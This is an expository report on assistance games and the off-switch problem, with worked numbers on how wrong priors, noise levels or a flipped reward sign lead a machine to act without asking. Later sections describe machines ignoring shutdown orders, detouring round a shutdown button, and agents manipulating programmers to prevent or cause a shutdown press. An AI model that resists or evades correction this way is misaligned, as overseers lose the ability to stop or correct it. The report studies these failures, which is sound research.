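# Where wrong targets reside in assistance games with misspecified human models

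## What an assistance game leaves its designer to specify

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share a goal that only the person knows. The machine tries to get her as much of what she wants as it can, and it has to work out what that is from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work builds on, under the name CIRL.

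Ordinarily a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the machine looks for behaviour that scores high. Designers often write such rules badly. In a textbook example repeated by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Assistance games respond to this old problem by not requiring the designer to say which reward function is the right one.

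The designer must still specify which reward functions a person might have, how probable each one is initially, and how a person with a given reward function behaves. Any of these can fail to match the actual person, and this mismatch is called misspecification. A misspecified machine can reason without error and still work effectively toward something the person does not want. It is not obvious whether to call this a false belief about the person or a wrong goal.

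### The parts of the game

In one example, a machine has to make someone's morning drink without being told whether she prefers tea or coffee. It observes her making her own drink on the first morning, and makes it for her from then on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell sketched a version of this example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI.

The example also shows how an assistance game differs from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a machine watches behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. A machine that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. As the 2016 paper puts it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" In an assistance game, the machine's reward comes from her having the coffee.

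Formally, a CIRL game is a list of six items:

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, where a state includes details such as what is on the counter. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of values that the reward parameter θ might take (here just "tea" and "coffee"), and R is the formula that computes a numerical reward from a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

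At the start, the human sees θ and the machine does not. In every round, both see the current state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because their payoffs are identical, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to program in either behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses the same six items, but changes the timing so that the human moves first and the machine sees her move before it answers.

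In the 2016 definition, both players know P₀, including the probabilities it gives to the possible rewards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain that either player can therefore calculate the machine's current beliefs, so the human can take them into account when choosing her actions. A real person, however, has never seen the machine's starting probabilities.

The other detail is easier to miss. The machine's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes in the history of states and actions and nothing else. Rewards are not among its inputs. Everything it learns about θ therefore comes through her behaviour, as read by whatever theory of her behaviour the designer supplied. This is a choice, and other versions of the game make it differently. In Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant sees the reward it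 actually earned each round, and the human's preferences may differ from round to round. An assistant like that can notice that its drinks go down badly without any theory of why she reached for the tea. (The guarantees in that paper do assume that the human follows a learning algorithm designed to pair with the assistant's, so assumptions about the human have not gone away altogether.)

### One morning, step by step

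The machine's reasoning runs in a loop. With the designer's contributions marked, it goes like this:

1. The machine starts with a probability for each value of θ, say 30 per cent for tea and 70 per cent for coffee. The designer wrote the two candidates together with the formula R, which make up the *reward space*. The designer also wrote the two percentages, the *prior*.
2. She makes herself a tea. The machine works out how probable that was if she prefers tea, and how probable if she prefers coffee. For this it needs a *human model*, the probability of each human action given the reward, and the designer wrote that too. One part of it, the *observation model*, covers what she could choose from and what she could see: both tins were full, and she knew which was which. The other part, the *rationality assumption*, covers how well she chooses, how far ahead she looks and what she is trying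 to do.
3. The machine multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure from step 2 and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the machine's posterior, its updated belief.
4. For each action it could take, the machine averages the reward over the posterior. It picks the action with the highest average, then waits for her next move.

Steps 3 and 4 are calculation. The machine's assumptions about people enter at steps 1 and 2, except that step 4 uses the reward formula again.

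Most designers assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice, under which the human is more likely to take better actions but still sometimes takes worse ones. This allows for people reaching for the wrong tin or fancying a change. If the designer instead assumed that she always takes the drink she prefers, seeing her take tea once would make the machine certain that she prefers tea, and it would assign zero probability to her taking coffee on a second morning.

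P(a | θ) is proportional to exp(Q(a; θ) / β)

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone whose reward parameter is θ, and β is the noise level throughout this report. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses β the same way and gives its limits for a choice between two options. The human becomes perfectly rational as β falls to zero, and her choice approaches 50/50 as β grows without bound. Many other papers, including Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's, put the parameter in the numerator, so a high value means a rational human.

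Now put numbers in. Let the preferred drink be worth 1 to her and the other drink 0, and set β to 1. A tea drinker then makes tea with probability e/(e + 1), about 73 per cent, and a coffee drinker makes tea with probability 27 per cent. Bayes' rule turns the prior of 30 per cent for tea into a posterior of

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27) ≈ 0.54

and the next morning the machine brews tea. Had the designer set β to 2, the same cup would have moved the probability of tea only to 41 per cent, and the machine would have brewed coffee. With β at 0.5 it would have reached 76 per cent. The person, the drink and the prior are the same in all three cases. The only difference is a number that the designer chose and that nobody in the kitchen can see.

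Assuming that the human acts at random or perfectly rationally is not a safe default either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steered a robot around a grid to teach it where the rewards lay, and varied how rational the robot expected her to be. The robot did best when it expected her to be moderately rational. It learned nothing from her route if it assumed she moved at random, and if it assumed she moved perfectly, too many different reward functions predicted the same route.

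### Solving the game, and what that assumes

The six items include the reward space and the prior, as Θ, R and P₀, but not a human model, which would specify how the human chooses. People add that model when they try to solve the game.

The 2016 paper's main theorem shows that a two-player CIRL game reduces to a one-player planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything that matters. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. In each round the coordinator picks an action for the machine and gives the human a rule, such as "make tea if you prefer tea, coffee if you prefer coffee". The human then follows the rule using her own θ. The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine needs to track only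 the current state and its belief about θ.

An early objection to this reduction was the amount of computation it requires. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator has |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|, options in each round. With two drinks, that makes eight options for two possible tastes and 2,048 for ten. Their method needs to search only over the machine's actions.

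The objection that matters more here is that the machine's half of the solution is optimal only if the human plays her half perfectly, and people don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this, calling it clearly infeasible to program both players with an agreed policy. Malik and colleagues relax the requirement to allow softmax choice, as long as the designer can say how the human's choices depend on the values of her actions. Another approach is to fix a human policy in advance and compute the machine's best reply to it, which again leaves a single-agent problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *AssistanceZero* and acknowledge that solving the game requires a model that predicts what the human will do. Both approaches replace the perfect human player of 2016 with an assumed model of the human, which the designer has to specify.

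For a long time, the observation model was an easy assumption to overlook. In the 2016 definition, both players see the whole state, and according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), earlier analysis of assistance games took this for granted.

Hadfield-Menell suggested on AXRP that a company with many users could fit the prior to data, while someone studying the worst case should make the set of possible rewards as broad as possible. He also said that much of the analysis of assistance games lacks a rigorous way to arrive at priors. On his account, even what θ represents is unclear. It might be what a person would want overall, in which case it may well stay constant, but it's doubtful that she knows it from the start, and its link to her behaviour could be very complicated. Or it might be how she feels today, in which case the usual models of behaviour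 fit better, but the assumption that θ never changes is wrong.

### The stated objective and the effective target

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the machine in an assistance game the "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and say that it gets better at this as it learns her reward function. We call this the stated objective. It is the same for every person and every kitchen, and its wording is hard to fault.

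No machine can act on that sentence alone. It acts on a ranking of the available actions, which step 4 computes from the posterior and the reward formula. This ranking is the machine's *effective target*. It governs what the machine does, and it depends on everything the designer built in and everything the machine has observed. On the second morning in the kitchen, the stated objective is her reward whatever β is, but the effective target is "tea over coffee" when β is 1 and "coffee over tea" when β is 2.

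A theorem in the 2016 paper identifies the effective target in games with two phases, in which the human first demonstrates and the machine then acts alone. In the second phase, the machine's best policy is to maximise reward as though θ were exactly the average of its belief. In the paper's example, θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. She can make two items, and she makes two staples. The machine initially considers all values of θ equally probable and assumes that people make two staples only when θ is below a third. It therefore spreads its belief evenly between 0 and a third and acts as if θ were one sixth. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, which at one sixth are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes the staples. But the assumption about her could be wrong, and she might have made two staples at any θ up to 0.6. If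 the true θ is 0.6, the machine's arithmetic is still correct, but the 90 staples are worth 36 to her and the mixed batch is worth 50.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) turns this into a general criticism. Assistance games do handle uncertainty better than methods that optimise a fixed target, it grants, but the machine still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, with the uncertainty inside the model. That seems right as a description of the loop. Whether it is a serious complaint depends on how wrong the model is and in which part. (The paper also doubts that people have a single reward function to find, which would be trouble for every version of the game.)

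### Capability failure, goal failure and two checks

A neighbouring literature has tried to distinguish machines that can't do the job from machines that do the wrong job well. It studies how trained systems, usually neural networks, behave in situations unlike those in their training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "failure of capability generalisation" for cases where the system stops doing anything sensible, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where it keeps acting capably but earns little of the intended reward and appears to be optimising some other reward. Their best-known case is a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

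Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition: the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task. Otherwise they call it a capability failure. One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed that partner and kept incurring penalties. Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent a goal internally, only that its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well.

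Current usage keeps this core idea. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) say that an agent misgeneralises its goal if it is fully capable when judged by another objective but very poor when judged by the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves a separate term, goal misspecification, for systems whose developer or user gave them an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal.

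The kitchen machine's failure doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The machine can brew coffee, so it doesn't lack capability. No one gave it a proxy for the person's reward, at least not in the stated objective. It also need not have learned anything odd from training, since it may have followed Bayes' rule exactly.

In such cases, the error behaves like an *inference error*, a wrong conclusion about the reward, if more evidence or better reasoning from the same inputs would have corrected the target. Otherwise, it behaves like a *goal error*, a wrong target that the machine pursues competently.

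In the evidence question, "more evidence" has to mean more of the kind the machine actually receives, interpreted through the human model it has. The machine with β at 2 brewed coffee for a tea drinker after seeing her make one cup of tea. If she makes tea again, its probability that she prefers tea rises from 41 to 54 per cent and it switches to tea. More evidence often corrects a poor prior in this way. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that Bayesian reasoning can recover from a probability that is wrong by a factor of two, but not from leaving out the true hypothesis altogether.

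Suppose that she prefers coffee but the coffee tin has been empty all along, and the machine's observation model represents it as full. With β at 1, ten mornings of tea make the machine about 99.99 per cent sure that she prefers tea, and every further morning makes it surer. Seeing the empty tin would help only if the designer had given the machine a way to treat the tin as relevant.

The clearest case of better reasoning helping comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained assistants to help a simulated human build houses in Minecraft. Assistants trained with a standard learning algorithm contributed between nothing and about 7 per cent of the target house, depending on the variant. With the same simulated human and houses, the researchers' own algorithm produced an assistant that contributed 27 per cent. The inputs had been good enough for that, but the first algorithm had used them poorly.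 Better reasoning doesn't help the machine with the empty tin, which already reasons perfectly from what it has. It can even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when systems plan with a biased estimate of reward, improving their model of how the world works may only make them better at pursuing the wrong thing.

It is less clear whether the two questions settle what kind of error a machine has made. Someone who counts the human model among the machine's beliefs can reply that a belief is still a belief even if no evidence will change it. The coin example raises the opposite difficulty. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Judged by the evidence question, the standard example of a goal failure was therefore correctable, but only during training.

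## A wrong prior in the off-switch game

A wrong prior is usually the easiest error to correct in an assistance game. In the kitchen example, a cup or two of tea was enough to correct it, because the machine saw her behaviour before its next decision. In the off-switch game, the machine can act before it has seen any behaviour, and it will do so if its prior is confident enough.

### Act, wait or switch off

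Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would leave its own off switch alone. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game the machine has one action in mind, worth some amount U to the human. She knows U, and the machine has only a prior over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

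- It can act at once, which gives her U.
- It can wait, which means announcing the action and letting her decide. If she allows it she gets U, and if she switches the machine off she gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. The machine takes both averages over its own prior, so the designer can get Δ wrong by misspecifying either the prior or the human model π.

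Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an assistant, could book Alice into an expensive hotel and considers every value of the booking from −40 to +60 equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers correctly, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, and Δ is 8.

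### A perfect human makes the prior harmless

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper covers a rational human, who allows the action whenever U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) )

If the machine would otherwise act, the second quantity is smaller and measures the harm her veto would prevent. If it would otherwise switch itself off, the first is smaller and measures the good her permission would add. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better as long as the prior leaves some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

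This theorem doesn't require the prior to be right. Neth's second version of the example makes Rob 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, with values spread evenly from −10 to +90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks. If Alice in fact hates the hotel, Rob's prior was badly wrong, but she says no and Rob doesn't book it.

The guarantee also assumes that Alice knows what the action is worth to her and that being asked is no burden. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the first assumption by letting the machine see things she can't. The second matters in the second hotel example, where Rob gains only half a unit by asking. If the time and bother of the question lower Alice's utility by more than that, Rob books without asking, even though she would have answered perfectly. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment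 Forum (a website for alignment research), points out that some burden is hard to avoid. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

The same post also points out that the guarantee holds as long as the machine believes the human is rational, even if she isn't. A designer could therefore deliberately set the noise level in the machine's model of her to zero, and the machine would wait however bad its prior was. But it would also take every mistaken approval at face value and draw false conclusions from it. Neth doubts that developers would use such a machine for anything important, because a machine that gives no probability to people sending misleading signals would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the board game Diplomacy.

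### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human err, using the same noisy rationality as in the kitchen. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

so she rarely gets it wrong when much is at stake and often does when little is. They also assume that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait under such a belief:

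Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

A correction is any case where she overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, that guess is to act, and she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

The second term, |μ| × Pr(correction), is what the machine would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with U. Random corrections, even if they were as frequent as hers, would never do better on average than choosing the better of acting and switching off. For a given chance of being corrected, this term grows with |μ|, because more is at stake each time she overrules the machine's best guess.

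The first term distinguishes her from lightning. The slope of π is how much more likely she is to allow the action when it becomes slightly more valuable to her, so its average measures how closely her decision follows her interests. The average slope shrinks if she is very noisy, or so predictable that she gives practically the same answer whatever U is. The variance multiplies it because a machine that is more uncertain about U gains more from an informative answer.

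When U is normally distributed, the average of U × π(U) equals μ × E[π] plus σ² × E[slope of π]. Substituting this standard identity into the definition of Δ and collecting the terms in μ gives the theorem.

A later result makes the role of the prior easier to see. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that under the same two assumptions waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

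|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With a standard deviation of 10 and a noise level of 5, the machine waits as long as the action's expected value is between −10 and 10. The limit falls from 10 to 2.5 if the designer either halves the standard deviation or raises the noise level to 20. Overconfidence about what she wants therefore lowers the limit in the same way as underestimating her judgement, and halving the standard deviation always has the same effect as quadrupling the noise level.

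Agrawal and colleagues also show that a machine that is too sure the action is bad has the same incentive not to wait as one that is too sure it is good. It switches itself off without asking the human. That is less alarming, though she may lose something she wanted.

Not waiting can also be correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good enough estimate of what it should do, the toddler's judgement is poor, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The same calculation leads an overconfident machine not to wait for a competent adult.

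### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to follow with only two possible values. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses this simplification to reduce the off-switch game to two probabilities, one for the machine's belief about which option the human prefers and one for whether she chooses rationally.

Let the action be worth either +10 or −10. The machine gives +10 a probability of p, which is above one half. The human allows a +10 action with probability q and a −10 action with probability 1 − q, so q is the probability that she gets it right. The expected values are then:

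- acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- waiting: 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the incentive to wait:

Δ = 10(q − p)

The machine's best guess is right with probability p, and the human is right with probability q. The machine therefore follows its own guess or defers to her, depending on which it estimates is more likely to be right. At a noise level of 5, q is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881. At a noise level of 10, it is 0.731.

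| Probability of +10 (p) | Assumed noise level | q | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 0.881 | 2.00 | 4.81 | +2.81 | wait |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.881 | 6.00 | 6.81 | +0.81 | wait |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.881 | 9.00 | 8.31 | −0.69 | act |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.731 | 6.00 | 5.31 | −0.69 | act |

Suppose the correct values are a prior probability of 0.8 and a noise level of 5, as in the second row, so the machine should wait. The designer got the prior wrong in the third row and the noise level wrong in the fourth. Both of those machines act at once, and both calculate the same disadvantage to waiting, 0.69. An outside observer therefore couldn't tell which number to fix.

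The rule can also be stated in terms of what the machine would believe after a veto. A machine that leans towards acting prefers to wait exactly when a veto would convince it to stop. With a noise level of 5 and a starting probability of 0.80 for +10, a veto would lower that probability to 0.35, and the machine would conclude that it should stop. If the probability starts at 0.95, a veto would lower it only to 0.72, and the machine would still judge the action worth taking. It doesn't wait in that case because it would have to obey a veto it disagreed with.

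The example has equal stakes on both sides, which is generous to the prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five numbers settle the matter. They are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how reliably the human judges each kind. The sizes can matter as much as the probability. In Neth's second hotel example Rob is 90 per cent sure, expects to gain 45 if right and expects to lose only 5 if wrong. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε in both directions, Rob stops asking once

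ε > (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 45) ≈ 1.2 per cent

With equal stakes and the same 90 per cent confidence, Rob would have asked Alice as long as her error rate was no more than 10 per cent. So even if a designer gets the odds exactly right, underrating how much Alice would hate a bad hotel can produce an assistant that doesn't ask.

### What the designer should aim for

An obvious remedy is to make the machine less certain about U than the facts warrant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by imagining a designer who knows from market research how U varies among customers, and whose machine gets a noisy reading of each customer's U. The designer can keep the machine uncertain by programming it to treat the readings as noisier than they are.

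In their simulations, the average value to customers was highest when the machine's variance matched that of the true posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives when every input is correct. More variance than that further increased the incentive to wait but lowered the value. Value fell faster when the machine had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain machine is bad at picking which action to propose. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

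The two mistakes can do different amounts of harm. In the example with a noise level of 5, suppose that the action is good for 60 per cent of customers. A machine that puts the figure at 95 per cent always acts and gives them an average payoff of 2.00, when waiting would have given them 4.81. If the action is instead good for 95 per cent and the machine puts the figure at 60, it always waits and gives them 8.31 instead of 9.00. Overconfidence therefore lowers the average payoff by 2.81, and underconfidence lowers it by 0.69. This favours leaning towards doubt when the designer isn't sure, although the figures depend on how good the customers' judgement is and on the assumption that asking them doesn't reduce the payoff.

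Neth takes the result as a reason to doubt that the game does what its inventors wanted. The game was appealing because the machine was supposed to defer even if nobody wrote down the correct reward function. Once people can send misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is "presumably" as hard to specify as the right reward. In *New paper*, which announces a reply to the off-switch paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks for shutdown guarantees that need only one small verified module to be correct, rather than an entire prior or reward formula.

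The word "presumably" is an important qualification, though. In the worked example with a noise level of 5, every prior from 0.5 to 0.88 leads the machine to wait, so the designer has plenty of room for error. The hotel example leaves Rob much less room, because the expected gain is much larger than the expected loss. It seems fairer to say that the prior has to be roughly right, and that the acceptable error depends on the stakes and on how often people misjudge them. But Neth is surely correct that a designer can't ignore the prior, and that when an action is irreversible, a single failure to ask may do lasting harm.

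### The signalling-game version

In the original game, the machine is given a prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the machine learns. The human first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options, which in the running example are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine uses these choices to update a prior over her whole utility function, then decides whether to impose a new recipe, leave things as they are or defer to her. Her choices are noisy, both in the message and when the machine defers.

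Their main proposition has four cases:

- If she is rational and the machine is certain of her utility, deferring is never worse than the alternatives.
- If she is rational and the machine is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If she makes mistakes and the machine is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she makes mistakes and the machine is uncertain, it depends on the numbers.

Real people and reasonable machines belong in the fourth case, where the proposition offers no guarantee. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring there.

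The game also assumes that the prior is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Benavoli and colleagues infer that a machine with no uncertainty about the human's utility must know it perfectly, so the model excludes a machine that is certain and wrong. They remark that their conclusions would hold without this link, because the machine's decision depends only on whether its belief has any spread. But what happens to the human also depends on whether that belief is correct. A machine that is certain helps her by ignoring her mistakes if its belief is correct, but if its belief is wrong, it ignores her when she is right.

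In their conclusion, they concede that a common-knowledge prior is unlikely in real applications, and leave the question of how much their results depend on it to future work. They also suggest looking for priors designed to favour deferring, particularly where the stakes are high. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a longer paper from the same group, keeps the assumption. It also responds to several criticisms, including one Neth makes, that a machine never has perfect access to what people want. It replies that the model has allowed for human error from the start. This is true, but the reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because human error is what makes the prior matter.

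### Would better reasoning or more evidence help?

Suppose the machine starts at 0.95 but the action is actually worth −10 to the person. Better reasoning won't protect her, because the machine has already computed Δ correctly from what it was given. A smarter machine with the same prior and noise level would also get −0.69.

Overconfidence can also come from bad reasoning. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine received 30 noisy choices and had to decide whether to defer. A machine that reduced its belief to a single best estimate never deferred. Machines that kept track of their uncertainty, even approximately, made decisions much closer to the optimal ones. The prior and the choices contained the uncertainty, but using a single estimate discarded it. By the standard of the previous section, this is an inference error, unlike a number that the designer set at 0.95.

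The off-switch game gives the machine little opportunity to correct a wrong prior with more evidence. The game lasts one round, so no evidence arrives after the machine has acted. The human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation of their model, and the machine observes that decision only if it waits. An overconfident machine doesn't wait, so its wrong prior keeps it from getting the evidence that could correct it. Repeating the same game wouldn't help, because the machine doesn't observe rewards. It would learn nothing from acting and would act again in every round.

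Yet a few vetoes would correct the machine. One would lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.72, low enough for it to wait the next time, and a second would lower it to 0.26. Even a machine that started at 99.9 per cent would fall below 50 per cent after four vetoes, provided that it treated each as a separate judgement rather than a repeat of the same mistake. The comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describe a machine that fails to do this. It is certain that you love vanilla ice cream, and when you ask for chocolate it attributes the request to a bias against admitting your plain tastes, so repeated requests don't change its belief.

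Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a repeated version of the game. The human gives an order in every round, and the robot sees the order whether or not it obeys. If the prior gives some probability to her true reward parameter, and the robot's model of her is right, its estimate converges on the truth. The same wrong prior that behaves like a goal error in the one-shot game is then a temporary inference error, because the robot no longer decides whether it receives evidence. A designer who can't be sure of the prior could therefore have people's verdicts reach the robot before it is free to act.

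The robot can still go wrong in the early rounds. Milli and colleagues show that some priors make it disregard her first order, even when that order would be optimal under a possible reward function. They compare it with a robot that ignores the prior and picks the reward parameter that makes her orders most probable. As long as the designer caps the size of the parameters, this second robot follows any first order that could be optimal. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also chooses the same actions if the designer gets the noise level wrong. However, it gets less expected reward than the optimal robot, at least when the prior and the noise level are correct.

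The two machines in the worked example, which acted for different reasons, also respond differently to evidence. Suppose that both now have to listen to her verdicts on the action. The estimate of the machine with the wrong prior moves quickly towards the truth. The machine that assumes a noise level of 10 learns more slowly, and the first veto lowers its estimate from 0.80 to 0.60. But its assumed noise level stays at 10, because the designer gave it no other values to consider. It will therefore act without asking again the next time it rates a new action at 80 per cent.

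## A sign error in the reward formula

A machine with a wrong prior still has the correct answer among its hypotheses, so a few vetoes can make that answer the most probable. A mistake in the reward formula can exclude the correct answer altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a single wrong sign. The paper, which MIRI announced, is a reply to the off-switch game, and its machines have the right prior over θ and a nearly perfect human to learn from.

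### A safe path and a risky path

Carey starts from the repeated game of orders that Milli and colleagues studied, but lets the machine's reward formula differ from the human's and adds a shutdown button to some states. He calls the result a supervision POMDP with imperfection.

The simplest version has no button. The machine makes one choice that matters, between a safe path with a reward of 1 and a risky path with a reward of 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of machines, the formula mistakenly has a plus sign instead of the minus.

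| Formula | Risky path if θ = 0 | Risky path if θ = 1 | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 2 − 52θ | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Faulty: 2 + 52θ | 2 | 54 | 1 |

Without an order from her, a working machine would value the risky path at −24 on average and take the safe path. Its model of her is that she gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. If she orders the risky path, it therefore gives θ = 0 a probability close to 1 and obeys. If she always gives the best order, a working machine earns her an average reward of 1.5.

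The faulty machine takes the risky path whatever she orders. If it gives θ = 1 a probability of p, it values the risky path at 2 + 52p, which ranges from 2 to 54, always more than 1. Her orders can influence the machine only by changing p, and no value of p would make it take the safe path. Milli and colleagues had already proved that, in general, a robot that acts on its estimate of the human's reward follows an order only if the order is optimal under at least one of the rewards it considers.

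When θ is 0, the fault does no harm, because both formulas give 2. When θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent of games (10 per cent of machines, half the time) and costs her 2.5 on average. Since neither path ever pays her more than 2, no way of giving orders can make up the loss. At best, the four combinations of machine and θ add up to

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

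The result depends on Carey's figures. With the same payoffs, the game would be worth playing if fewer than about 6 per cent of machines had the fault. But the −50 is also arbitrary, and with a worse outcome, a much rarer fault would be enough to make the game not worth playing.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a real error of this kind, in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was in training. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The flipped reward would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while optimising for negative sentiment.

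### Adding a shutdown button

Carey next adds a button partway along the risky path. When the machine gets there, the human can order it to shut down, which gives a reward of 0. If the machine can choose whether to obey, the button changes nothing, because the faulty machine calculates a reward of at least 2 for carrying on and ignores the order. In the off-switch game, a veto was evidence about the action's value, but the faulty machine can only interpret this veto as one of the human's rare mistakes.

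In another version, the designers hard-code the shutdown. The machine always obeys a shutdown order, knows that it will, and otherwise chooses as before. Carey suggests that the human always order the safe path first, then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. Working machines then earn her 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. She can do better by using what she knows about θ. If she orders the risky path whenever θ is 0 and uses the shutdown button only when θ is 1, the average rises to 1.45, nearly what she would get if no machine were faulty.

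The faulty machine also uses the faulty formula to predict what she will do, which is why it walks up to a button it can't resist. Someone whose reward followed that formula would have no reason to stop a machine on its way to 2 or 54, so the machine predicts a shutdown order less than 1 per cent of the time.

That small chance is enough to undo the repair if the machine has another route. In Carey's next version, it can go round the button and reach the same reward. The faulty machine does so because the detour carries no penalty and removes the risk that she will shut it down by mistake. The average loss is 2.5 again, although the shutdown code still works perfectly.

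### Paying the machine to shut down

Designers could instead change how much the machine gains by shutting down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already studied this for agents in general in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They proved that an agent will give up some reward to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is too low, and will give up some reward to get the button pressed if the reward for shutting down is too high.

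For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and its programmers press it half the time. The agent can manipulate them to change the chance of a press to either 10 or 90 per cent, but doing so reduces its reward to 9 if nobody presses. The agent will try to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75, and to cause it if that reward is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues point out that the second case could be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

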